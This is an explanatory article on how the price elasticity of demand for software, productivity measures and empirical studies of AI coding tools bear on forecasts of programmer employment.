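# How Elastic Is the Demand for Software? The Key Unknown in Forecasting AI's Effect on Programmer Employment

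## Why the number of programmers depends on how much software people want

Millions of people are programmers in the broad sense that their main paid work is making software. Since the early 2020s, AI tools have taken over a growing part of that work, so the same amount of software now takes fewer hours of human labor. People disagree about how this affects employment. If one programmer could do the work of two, the world could employ half as many programmers, the same number, or more.

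If AI doubles each programmer's output, the number of programmers employers need depends on how much software people want. If people want the same amount, half the programmers can make it. If they want twice as much, everyone keeps a job, and if they want three times as much, employers need 50 percent more programmers. Researchers can time programmers working with an AI tool. It is much harder to find out how much more software people would buy at a lower price, and nobody has measured it well.

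Three generations of AI coding tools are in use in late 2026. Autocomplete tools suggest the next few lines as a programmer types. Some agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps toward a goal) work alongside a developer, editing files and running the program as the developer directs them in ordinary language. Other agents work alone on a whole assignment, such as adding a feature or finding a bug, planning, writing, testing and correcting the code before a person looks at the result.

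### The basic terms

Labor productivity is the amount of finished software that a programmer produces in a given time. If a scheduling app used to take four people a year to build and now takes two, labor productivity has doubled. A tool that doubles the speed of writing code raises labor productivity by less than that, because it doesn't shorten the weeks spent deciding what the app should do.

Employers want programmers only because somebody wants the software. Economists call this derived demand. A bakery hires bakers because customers want bread. Similarly, a hospital that wants a new appointment system creates work for programmers, and the amount of work depends on the size of the system and how many hours each part takes.

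The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity that people buy when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose 1,000 firms buy an accounting program at $100 each, and the seller cuts the price to $99. If 1,020 firms now buy it, the quantity has risen by 2 percent and the elasticity is 2. If only 1,005 firms buy it, the elasticity is 0.5. Demand is called elastic when its elasticity is above one and inelastic when it is below one.

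A price cut raises total spending on the program only if elasticity is above one. With 1,020 buyers, spending rises from $100,000 to $100,980, but with 1,005 buyers it falls to $99,495. Programmers are paid out of spending on software, so if their wages and their share of the revenue stay the same, cheaper software supports more of them only when total spending on software rises.

The elasticity of demand for software is easy to misjudge for two reasons. First, sales can grow because of something other than price, such as rising incomes or a new device like the smartphone. Economists call this a demand shift, and it is hard to distinguish from a response to lower prices in raw sales figures. Second, demand for one product can be much more elastic than demand for all software. When a seller of accounting programs cuts its price, many of the new customers come from a rival, so demand for that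 program may be very elastic even though the total amount of accounting software sold hardly changes. Employment for programmers as a group depends on the elasticity of demand for software as a whole.

### What exposure measures leave out

Many of the best-known numbers about AI and jobs are exposure measures, which estimate how many of a job's tasks AI could speed up or perform but contain no information about demand. The most influential comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. It counted a task as exposed if a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), or software built on one, would cut the time the task takes a person by at least half. It estimated that around 80 percent of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and roughly 19 percent could have at least half affected.

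Readers often take such figures as forecasts of job loss. In their March 2026 essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla describe a recent case. Over a weekend, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built a dashboard that ranked occupations by exposure, and people shared it on social media as a list of jobs about to vanish. Karpathy then explained that the scores were a language model's quick estimates of how digital each job is. The project's website had included this caveat from the start, but few people on X paid attention to it.

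Even a careful reader cannot tell from an exposure score whether employment will rise or fall. If half of the working time in a job goes to exposed tasks, and AI halves the time those tasks take, each unit of output needs a quarter less labor. For the same exposure score, employment then falls by a quarter if buyers want the same output as before, stays the same if they want a third more, and rises by about 12 percent if they want 50 percent more.

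### Calculators, truck drivers and the number of tasks

According to Imas and Shukla, the elasticity of consumer demand and the number of tasks in a job determine whether exposure to AI helps or harms workers.

They illustrate demand with a small calculator factory. Ten workers each make one calculator a day, and the factory sells all ten. Then each worker becomes able to make ten a day, which lowers costs and the price. If consumers still want about ten calculators a day, one worker can make them and the factory fires the other nine. If the lower price raises sales to 50 a day, the factory needs five workers. It has to sell 100 a day to keep all ten, and at 150 a day it hires five more.

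The essay puts the threshold at an elasticity of one and links the case in which hiring rises to Jevons's paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led to more coal use. The threshold is exactly one only if labor is the only cost and the whole saving reaches buyers as a lower price, and real software firms only partly meet these conditions. The essay doesn't give an elasticity for software either, and Imas has separately called for collecting price data that would let economists estimate such numbers.

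Their less familiar argument, about the number of tasks, builds on a model that Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring job, doing one task badly lowers the value of the whole product, so the model multiplies the qualities of the tasks instead of adding them. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb later applied the model to automation. A worker spreads *h* hours evenly over *n* tasks, and each hour adds *a* units of quality to a task, so output is (*ah*/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If a machine takes over *k* of the tasks and does each at quality *θ*, the worker can spread all *h* hours over the rest, and output becomes *θ*<sup>*k*</sup> × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>.

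Suppose a worker has 40 hours to divide among four tasks, each hour spent on a task adds one unit to its quality, and output is the product of the four qualities. Ten hours on each task gives an output of 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000. If a machine takes over two of the tasks at the same quality of 10, the worker can spend 20 hours on each of the other two, and output rises to 10 × 10 × 20 × 20, or 40,000. Even if the machine's quality were only 5, the worker's extra time on the other tasks would keep output at 10,000. Imas and Shukla call this the focus effect, and it is why they expect partial automation to raise wages in many jobs. The size of the gain depends heavily on multiplying the qualities; if they were added instead, the first machine would raise output by only half.

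A job with many tasks also gives an employer less reason to automate any one of them. Suppose automating one task costs $10 million. If it is the last task that still needs a person, the employer saves the salaries of everyone in that job. If 19 other tasks remain, the employer must keep paying people to do them. For this reason the essay treats long-haul truck drivers, whose exposure scores are moderate, as more at risk than management consultants, whose scores are high. Driving is most of a trucker's job, while a consultant also talks to clients, coordinates a team and decides what the analysis is for.

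A reader commenting on the essay argued that if firms wait to invest until only one human task is left, workers in many-task jobs will grow steadily more valuable and then lose their jobs very suddenly. If this is right, years of good employment figures are weak evidence about what will happen once the last task is automated.

Software development looks like a many-task job of the O-ring kind, and a programmer whose code only partly works is one of the essay's examples. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, updated in August 2026, lists analyzing what users need, designing each piece of a system, planning how the pieces fit together, maintaining the result and documenting it. As long as people are needed for some of these tasks, AI mainly raises each developer's output, and demand for software determines how many developers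 there are. If agents working alone could do every task more cheaply than a person, even very elastic demand would not keep programmers employed.

### Who counts as a programmer

"Programmer" has a narrower meaning in US statistics than in everyday speech. The statistics separate software developers, who design software and oversee its development, from computer programmers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* describes the programmers' job as turning those designs into instructions a computer can follow. In practice the two jobs overlap, since some developers write their own code and some programmers also design software.

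Computer programmers are the smaller group, and Bessen (2026) points out in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* that the occupation has been shrinking for decades. In March 2025, Rogelberg (2025), in *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted to its lowest*, reported the fewest people in this narrow category since 1980. Part of such a decline can come from reclassifying jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects AI to automate repetitive programming tasks and some of the more skilled ones to move to developers. When a job fits two occupations, the bureau classifies it under the one that requires more skill (*Frequently Asked Questions*). A computer programmer who hands routine coding to an AI tool and spends the freed hours on design could therefore be counted as a software developer without changing employer.

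The totals also depend on the source. The household survey interviews people each month about their own work. The employment projections are the government's ten-year forecasts, which start from figures based mainly on employers' reports.

| Occupation | Household survey, 2025 average | Employment projections, starting figure |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | about 2,254,000 people | 1,717,800 jobs (2025) |
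| Computer programmers | about 381,000 people | 121,200 jobs (2024) |

The household figures here are the labor force minus the unemployed in each occupation, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*. Bessen gives a higher and more recent number, 2.5 million developers in February 2026. Some of the difference between 2.5 million and 1.7 million comes from the different dates, but the 2025 figures alone still differ by more than half a million developers.

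Self-employment explains little of the gap. The employer survey leaves out people who work for themselves, but the projections add them back in from household data, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections Data Overview*. Second jobs don't explain the gap either. The projections count a person with two jobs twice, which should make the employer-based total larger, not smaller.

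That leaves classification as the most likely cause. Household surveys base occupation on what people say about their own jobs. The Census Bureau's *About Occupation* describes how this works in another large household survey: respondents write down their main occupation and duties, and software and clerks code the answers. In employer surveys, companies report job titles and duties for their whole staff, and specialists at the statistics agency assign the occupations.

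Household and employer surveys can disagree widely about the size of an occupation. *Are the New Jobs Good Jobs?* (Abraham and Spletzer, 2010) found that 10.5 percent of employed people held management jobs in the 2004 household data, while managers filled only 4.8 percent of jobs in the employer data. People may describe their work in grander terms than their employer would. The household survey shows more software developers and more programmers than the employer survey does, so confusion between those two labels cannot fully explain the difference. Employers probably report some of these people under other headings, such as systems analyst.

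For tracking AI's effect, how quickly a source reflects changes matters as much as the level of employment it reports. The employer survey pools three years of responses, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that sudden changes in an occupation show up only gradually and discourages using the data to follow trends. The household survey reacts faster, but its figures for small occupations fluctuate widely. In *Employed full time*, a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, the number of full-time computer programmers falls from 422,000 in 2022 to 325,000 in 2024, then rises 8 percent to 352,000 in 2025, the year of the alarming headline.

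## The arithmetic that links productivity, price and jobs

When programmers become more productive, each piece of software takes less labor, so its price falls and people buy more of it. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, models these two effects for a competitive industry, using cloth as the example. If *L* workers each make *A* units, output is *A* × *L*. If wages are the only cost and competition eliminates profit, the price is the wage divided by *A*. Buyers want some quantity *D* at that price, so the industry employs *L* = *D*/*A* workers. A rise in *A* therefore reduces employment directly, but it also lowers the price, which increases *D* and therefore employment.

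Suppose the elasticity of demand, *e*, is the same at every price, and let *A* now stand for the factor by which productivity rises, so that *A* = 2 is a doubling. The price falls to 1/*A* of its old level and the quantity sold grows by a factor of *A*<sup>*e*</sup>. Each unit needs 1/*A* as much labor, so employment changes by a factor of *A*<sup>*e* − 1</sup>.

| Productivity rises by a factor of | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 1.5 | *e* = 2 |
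|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |

A value of 0.71 means that 71 of every 100 programmers keep their jobs. At an elasticity of one, the threshold that Imas and Shukla use, employment never changes. The more productivity rises, the more it matters whether the elasticity is above or below one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts most productivity gains measured in real workplaces, across all kinds of jobs, at 15 to 30 percent. A gain of 30 percent would cut employment by 12 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and raise it by 14 percent at 1.5.

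The bottom row of the table is somewhat doubtful, because for employment to grow tenfold at an elasticity of 2, people would have to buy a hundred times as much software. Elasticity may also fall as people meet their most valuable needs for software. If it were 1.5 while productivity doubled and 0.5 while productivity rose another fivefold, employment would first grow by 41 percent and then drop to 37 percent below where it started.

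### When programming is only part of the price

Software buyers also pay for sales staff, customer support, servers and offices. Suppose a program sells for $100, of which $50 pays for programming. The other $50 doesn't change, and the firm uses inputs in fixed proportions, so each unit sold needs the same amount of everything else however cheap programming becomes. If programmers' productivity doubles, the programming cost falls to $25 and the price to $75.

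Sales must still double to keep every programmer employed, but the price now falls by only 25 percent. The break-even elasticity, at which a productivity gain leaves the number of programmers unchanged, is therefore about 2.4 (the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 100/75). An elasticity of 1.5, which raised employment by 41 percent in the simplest case, now lowers it by 23 percent.

The break-even elasticity also rises with the size of the productivity gain. A tenfold gain lowers the price only to $55, and the break-even elasticity is then 3.9. The price would still be $50 even if programming were free, so further gains eventually hardly lower the price but still reduce the labor in each unit.

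Fixed proportions are probably too strict an assumption. When programming gets cheaper, a firm can use more of it in place of other inputs. It might build a self-service help page and employ fewer support staff, or have programmers rewrite slow code to rent fewer servers. The elasticity of substitution, written *σ* (sigma), measures how easily a firm can do this. If programming labor becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the other inputs, the firm uses *σ* percent more of it relative to them.

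Angrist (2024), in *Labor Demand*, a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the standard formula for how employment responds to the wage. If *s* is labor's share of cost, a 1 percent wage cut raises employment by *s* × *e* + (1 − *s*) × *σ* percent. The *s* × *e* part is the scale effect: the price falls by *s* percent and buyers respond. The rest is the substitution effect, as firms shift toward the cheaper input. A 1 percent gain in programmers' productivity lowers the cost of getting work done just as a wage cut would, but it also means that each piece of work needs 1 percent less labor. For a small gain, then:

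percentage change in employment per 1 percent of productivity = *s* × *e* + (1 − *s*) × *σ* − 1

When labor is the only cost, *s* is 1 and the formula reduces to *e* − 1. When labor is half the cost, the break-even elasticity depends on substitution. It is 2 if no substitution is possible (*σ* = 0), 1.5 if *σ* is 0.5, and 1 if *σ* is 1. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) assumes a *σ* of 1 in its model of software development. Developers in the model combine their own labor with existing software, so better software makes the next program cheaper to write and gains compound. When *σ* is 1, the break-even elasticity is 1 whatever labor's share of cost. But that value is a convenient modeling choice, and nobody has shown that it describes software firms.

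Economists summarize the wage formula in four rules, the Hicks–Marshall laws of derived demand. Employment responds more strongly to the cost of labor when firms can easily substitute other inputs for labor, when demand for the product is elastic, and when firms can buy more of the other inputs without raising their prices much. According to Angrist, the response is also stronger when labor is a larger share of cost, but only if *e* is greater than *σ*. This fourth rule is often taught without that condition.

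These rules assume small changes, and AI's effect may not be small. *The elasticity of derived demand, factor substitution, and product demand* traces an error in John Hicks's original derivation to his treating cost shares as constant. In the $100 program, doubling productivity reduces programming's share of the price from half to a third ($25 of $75), so further productivity gains lower the price by less. The break-even elasticity for a doubling is therefore 2.4, rather than the 2 given by the small-change formula.

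### How much of the saving reaches buyers

Sellers may keep part of the saving. *Cost pass-through* (Williams, Durand and colleagues, 2014), a review for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, distinguishes between pass-through measured in money and in percentages, and the difference is large when profit margins are high. Suppose a $100 program includes $80 of programming labor and $20 of profit, and doubled productivity cuts the labor cost by $40. If the seller passes on the full $40, the price falls by 40%, although the cost has fallen by 50%.

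| What the seller does | New price | Break-even elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps profit at 20 percent of the price | $50 | 1 |
| Keeps profit at $20 | $60 | 1.4 |
| Passes on half of the saving | $80 | 3.1 |
| Leaves the price alone | $100 | none |

In the last case, half the programmers lose their jobs no matter how elastic demand is, because the price doesn't fall. A seller that keeps its percentage profit margin constant changes employment by the same proportion as a perfectly competitive industry would. A monopoly employs fewer people to begin with because it charges more and sells less, but market power makes productivity gains worse for workers only when the percentage margin widens as costs fall.

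How much of a cost saving a firm passes on to buyers depends on the shape of demand. Demand is linear if each further dollar off the price brings in the same number of extra sales. Baraldi and Rojas note in a summary of the theory that a monopolist passes on at most half of a saving when demand is linear, but more than the whole saving in dollars when demand has constant elasticity. With linear demand, competition raises pass-through. *Does competition increase pass-through?* (Ritz 2019) gives a formula that puts pass-through at 50 percent for a monopoly, 67 percent for two equal rivals and 80 percent for four. But this textbook result assumes that each extra unit costs the same to produce. Ritz shows that tougher competition can lower pass-through if extra units become more expensive as a firm produces more.

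This theory fits software awkwardly because it is about the cost of producing one more unit. Programming is a per-unit cost when a hospital commissions a system, but it is mostly an upfront cost for a packaged product, where one more copy costs next to nothing. Cheaper development therefore gives the seller no immediate reason to cut the price of an existing product. But it makes new products worth launching and lets rivals enter the market, which can lower prices over time. Williams and colleagues accept that firms sometimes pass on upfront costs too, and advise checking this case by case. Pass-through in packaged software could therefore be slow, even if it is eventually high.

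Early anecdotes suggest that AI's savings are reaching software buyers slowly. Hwang (2025), who writes a newsletter on business software, reported that software companies kept raising prices through 2024 and into 2025, often by bundling AI features into subscriptions. This is weak evidence about the price of a given amount of software, because a subscription with new features isn't the same product as before, but it does count against the idea that AI's savings reach buyers automatically.

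### What AI itself costs

Some of the saving goes to the companies that supply the AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts the bill at $100 to $250 a month per developer for moderate use and $500 to $2,000 for heavy use of agents. Suppose a developer costs an employer $12,000 a month and AI doubles that person's output. With a $250 bill, each unit of software costs 51 percent of what it did, and the break-even elasticity in the simplest case rises only from 1 to 1.03. With a $2,000 bill, each unit costs 58 percent of what it did, and the break-even elasticity is 1.3. The paper also counts the time developers spend writing specifications (45 to 90 minutes for a medium-sized feature) and checking the AI's suggestions, which belongs in the productivity figure because it is human work.

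Bills can grow even while AI gets cheaper. AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text a few characters long. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, while the quality-adjusted price fell. The study could not establish that the lower price caused the increase. Its estimates of how usage responds to price were negative with some statistical methods and positive with another.

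At current prices, the AI bill is a minor correction to the calculation, but an opinion article in ThePrint describes how it could become the largest one. If a few suppliers dominated the market, they could base their prices on the value of the labor that AI displaces and charge well above the cost of running the computers. In the example, a supplier could charge up to $12,000 a month per developer. At that price, the employer would pay as much for each unit of software as before and would have no saving to pass on. Half the programmers would still lose their jobs, because each unit would need half the labor. Competition between AI suppliers therefore matters for programmer employment.

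### When programmers are scarce

All these calculations assume that employers can hire any number of programmers at today's pay. But programmers take years to train, and employers who want more of them have to raise pay. If a 1 percent rise in pay brings in *v* percent more programmers, employment in the simplest case changes by a factor of *A*<sup>*v*(*e* − 1)/(*v* + *e*)</sup> instead of *A*<sup>*e* − 1</sup>.

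If productivity doubles and *v* = 1, a demand elasticity of 1.5 raises employment by 15 percent instead of 41, and pay also rises by 15 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls by 21 percent instead of 29, and pay also falls by 21 percent. The break-even elasticity is still one. Limited supply makes the change in headcount smaller in both directions, and the rest of the adjustment occurs through wages.

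If the number of programmers were fixed, an elasticity of 1.5 would raise their pay by 26 percent. Steady employment is therefore poor evidence that the elasticity of demand is close to one, unless pay has also held steady.

### Faster workers and automated tasks

So far AI has made programmers faster. Bessen distinguishes this from automation that replaces workers completely, which he describes as rare in the 2019 chapter. AI can also take over some tasks and leave the rest to people. Slides for a labor economics course at MIT (2026) define automation as moving tasks from labor to capital, and list lower demand for labor as its first effect.

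If AI takes over half of a programmer's working hours at no cost, each unit of software needs half as much labor, just as if the programmer's productivity had doubled. As AI improves further, employers get more software for each dollar of wages if it makes programmers faster, but if it competes with programmers for the same tasks, employers have more reason to use AI instead as it gets better or cheaper.

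Angrist's notes also give a formula for this case. If the price of the other input, now AI, falls by 1 percent, employment changes by (1 − *s*) × (*e* − *σ*) percent, where *σ* measures how easily AI replaces programmers. The break-even elasticity becomes *σ* instead of one. Suppose labor is half the cost, *e* is 1.5 and *σ* is 3. A 1 percent gain in the programmers' own productivity raises employment by 1.25 percent because firms shift toward labor, while a 1 percent fall in the price of AI lowers it by 0.75 percent because firms shift away from labor.

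Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, build a model of the whole economy around this comparison. Each occupation produces its output with workers and machines, and the machines in some occupations become more productive. When the cost of one occupation's output changes by 1 percent relative to another's, its relative wage changes by

(*σ* − *ψ*) / (*κ* + *σ* − 1) percent

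Here *ψ* (psi) is the elasticity of demand for the occupation's output, and *κ* (kappa) measures how readily workers move between occupations. Better machines lower the cost of that output. If *σ* is larger than *ψ*, the occupation's relative wage falls and workers leave. If *ψ* is larger, demand for the output grows enough to raise wages and employment. If the two are equal, relative wages don't change. Worker mobility affects the size of the change and whether it appears mainly in pay or in headcount, but not its direction.

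The paper sets *σ* at 2.51 for scientific technicians and uses a demand elasticity of 1.34 throughout. With these values, if all workers moved as easily as it estimates young workers do (*κ* of about 4.7), a 10 percent fall in relative cost would lower the technicians' relative wage by about 2 percent and their relative employment by about 9 percent.

Carpena and Galle then apply the full model to large language models. They start from an experiment in which consultants with access to GPT-4 finished tasks 25 percent faster, and scale that gain to each occupation's exposure. Real wages rise for everyone because output becomes cheaper. Pay for scientific technicians grows by 3.5 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for mechanics and transport workers. The technicians' share of employment falls by 2.5 percent, while the share of mechanics and transport workers grows by almost 1.5 percent.

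The model does not forecast programmer employment, because it divides the workforce into nine broad occupations and does not separate programmers out. Its demand elasticity of 1.34 comes from earlier research on capital equipment and describes how buyers switch between the output of those broad groups, so it isn't an estimate for software. Carpena and Galle know of no direct estimate of how easily language models replace workers in each occupation. They chose a range for this elasticity, *σ*, of 0.9 to 3, guided by older technologies and by early signs that employment is falling in jobs where people use AI mainly to automate. Because they chose *σ* partly to fit those job losses, the model can't serve as separate evidence for them. The model is useful mainly for comparing the two elasticities, which shows that a demand elasticity above one is not enough to prevent job losses if AI replaces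 workers easily.

*σ* can also change over time. *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?* (Narayanan and Pace, 2025) assumes, to keep the mathematics simple, that it rises steadily as AI improves. In the paper's model, buyers choose between AI-made and human-made products. While *σ* is below one, AI cannot take over the market however cheap it becomes, because buyers still want human work alongside it. Once *σ* is above one, AI's share of spending grows as its price falls. If the demand elasticity stayed at 1.5, cheaper AI would add programming jobs while *σ* was 0.5 but remove them once *σ* reached 3.

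*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) also finds large job losses at an elasticity above one, in a simulation where firms can fill positions with people or AI workers. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, more through reduced hiring than through layoffs. The rise is only 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 points at 8, although AI does about a third of the work in every case. When demand is very elastic, firms grow enough to put the AI workers in new positions; otherwise they put them in existing ones.

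### One firm and the whole market

A productivity gain can add jobs at a single firm, because the firm can win customers from its rivals, even when the same gain at every firm would reduce jobs across the industry. Suppose demand for one firm's program has an elasticity of 5, while demand for all such programs together has an elasticity of 0.8. If only this firm becomes 11 percent more productive and cuts its price by 10 percent, its sales rise by 69 percent and it needs 52 percent more programmers. If every firm does the same, customers have no reason to switch, so total sales rise by only 9 percent and the industry needs 2 percent fewer programmers.

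Pass-through also depends on how many firms share the saving, which complicates the comparison. Williams and colleagues report that firms typically pass on less of a saving when they alone receive it than when the whole industry does. In a perfectly competitive market, a firm that alone receives a saving passes on none of it, because it can keep selling at the market price and keep the difference. An early adopter of AI may therefore earn higher profits for a while and take business from its rivals, and prices may fall only once the rivals have the same tools.

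Evidence from individual firms can thus look better for workers than the market-wide effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) studied AI use at US firms up to 2023, mostly before generative AI. Within a firm, a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's average exposure to the AI the firm had adopted cut that occupation's share of the firm's jobs by about 14 percent. But firms that adopted AI grew faster, which roughly offset the losses. Food preparation workers, whose tasks have little exposure to AI, lost employment share because their employers did not use AI and grew more slowly. Some of the adopters' growth may have come at competitors' expense, and that part would disappear if every firm adopted AI.

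The same difficulty affects research on programmers. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of firms that use the coding tool GitHub Copilot, splits the effect on a firm's employment into changes in the amount of software work it takes on, how it divides that work among roles, and how productive its workers are. The data cover hiring and headcount but not the amount of software work, and managers may be hiring based on what they expect AI to do later. Even a clear rise in hiring at these firms would not tell us the market elasticity, because the extra work could come from new demand for software or from contracts taken from rivals.

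## How far AI reduces the human work in finished software

The calculations so far took the productivity factor *A* as given. Published figures for programmers who use AI run from about 1.1 to 17. Researchers who count lines of code get the high figures, and those who count finished work get the low ones.

### From code to a product in use

Suppose a developer adds online payment to a clinic's booking app. The developer writes lines of code in several files and saves each group of related changes, with a short description, as a commit. When the feature seems complete, the developer opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the changes. A reviewer reads the code, may ask for corrections, and merges it into the main version. A repository, usually one for each project, holds the code and its history. From time to time the team packages the current version, numbers it and publishes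 it as a release. Patients may or may not use the new feature. Buyers pay for software that works, so the calculation should use AI's effect as measured near the end of this process.

The most direct way to measure AI's effect is to time people working with and without it. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, timed experienced developers of open-source software. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. In a second round that began in August 2025, ten returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4 percent less, though neither result was clearly different from zero (METR 2026).

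METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and other developers declined to take part. The experiment therefore missed much of the work on which AI helps most. Even a perfect experiment would measure only the time spent on single tasks, which is an early part of the chain.

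### Seventeen times the code, 30 percent more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the whole process, from writing code to shipping it, for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant site for storing and sharing code. It combines public activity on the site with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool.

By 2025 many developers used AI privately, so apparent non-users made a poor comparison group. The researchers instead paired each adopter of a tool with a similar developer from exactly one year earlier. Both had to be active on the matching date, because people often pick up new tools when they are busy. The table shows how much more the adopters produced 21 to 30 weeks after they started, when the initial surge of experimenting had subsided.

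| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three (before AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 |

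The last column adds up the effects of the three generations. Developers with all three made about 180 percent more commits, but they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases. Part of the rise in lines of code may be padding, since agents tend to write longer code than people, but padding can't explain why commits rose so much more than releases.

Busy periods could still inflate the results, so the researchers repeated the comparison for two products that contain no AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, showed no lasting increase in commits. Adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging programs, settled at 23 percent more commits, though Docker itself may have caused some of that increase. Even if the whole increase were bias, most of the 109 percent increase for interactive agents would remain.

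The 30 percent figure for releases is rough, with errors in both directions. It excludes the effect of autonomous agents, because the researchers couldn't separate an agent's contribution to a release from the developer's. But it is also an average of individual percentage gains, and interactive agents raised commits by 217 percent in the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent in the most active quarter, who produce most of the software. If releases follow the same pattern, total output rose by less than the average suggests. The gains in releases also range from 29 percent for Claude Code to about zero for GitHub Copilot's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex. Counting releases also doesn't measure their size or quality.

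### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four marketplaces to see whether the extra software reached anyone. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. After a long decline, new apps in Google's Play Store reached a low of about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

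Use of new apps did not rise with their supply. For the three stores with usage data, the researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The total stayed roughly flat at Apple and Google and continued to fall at Chrome. More of the new products had almost no audience. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79 to 86 percent during 2025, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads grew from 18 to 31 percent.

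The researchers offer two explanations but cannot distinguish between them. The additional apps may be worse, because AI makes it easy to publish an app but people still have to test it, polish it and adapt it to what users want. Or the apps may be as good as before, but users have limited attention and search rankings have limited space. The researchers add that the agents had been available for barely a year and new apps take time to find users.

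The flat usage does not show that demand is inelastic, because many apps were already free and cheaper development could not lower their price. The finding matters more for the productivity figure, because if many of the additional releases are apps that nobody wants, useful software per developer rose by less than 30 percent.

### Inside companies, the work piles up at review

Public GitHub projects include a lot of hobby work, and app stores leave out the software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The August version covers about 700 firms and 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026, and compares firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all.

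Early coding assistants raised lines of code by 12 percent, commits by 9 percent and pull requests by 5 percent, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. These gains are much smaller than those on GitHub, probably because the study compares whole firms, including employees who rarely use the new tools.

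Chen and Stratton measured finished work using records from Jira, a program in which teams list each piece of work as an "issue" and close it once the code is running in the product. After firms adopted agents, the number of closed issues did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than 12 percent. The number of completed projects did not clearly rise either. To check whether firms were closing fewer but larger issues, the researchers used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

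The extra code was waiting for review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers asked for corrections to a larger share of the changes.

A revision in November 2026, with data up to August, replaces some of these numbers. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff 2026) summarizes the new results. Agents now raise lines of code by 44 percent and pull requests by 36 percent. Closed issues rise by about 14 percent, a borderline result that is above the earlier upper limit of 12 percent. Pull requests take 56 percent longer to be approved after they are opened. Firms have shifted labor from coding, where it fell by an estimated 23 percent, to review, where it rose by an estimated 43 percent.

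Firms can't easily clear the review queue by hiring, because 83 percent of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, so the slower reviews may be catching mistakes in the additional code. Woodruff cautions that companies willing to pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor guide to serious outages.

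Counting closed issues may also understate the benefit. Jellyfish, commenting on an earlier version of the study, suggested that engineers spend part of the saved time on more testing, cleaning up old code or harder problems. Customers may value this work, but it doesn't produce more features. Jellyfish has a commercial interest in reassuring its customers, but the suggestion is plausible.

With these figures, the simplest formula from the previous section, in which labor is the only cost, gives the following changes in employment.

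| What researchers counted | Gain in output | Employment if *e* = 0.5 | Employment if *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed issues at firms | 14% | −6% | +7% |
| Releases on GitHub | 30% | −12% | +14% |
| Commits on GitHub | 180% | −40% | +67% |

A forecast that treats commits as finished software will predict a much larger change in employment, up or down, than one based on finished software itself. On the evidence up to mid-2026, 15 to 30 percent is a reasonable working estimate of the productivity gain.

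### What the employment estimates can and cannot rule out

Chen and Stratton also found no change in employment that they could attribute to AI. For agents, the August version rules out falls of more than 2.9 percent in a firm's total headcount and more than 13.8 percent in the number of its engineers.

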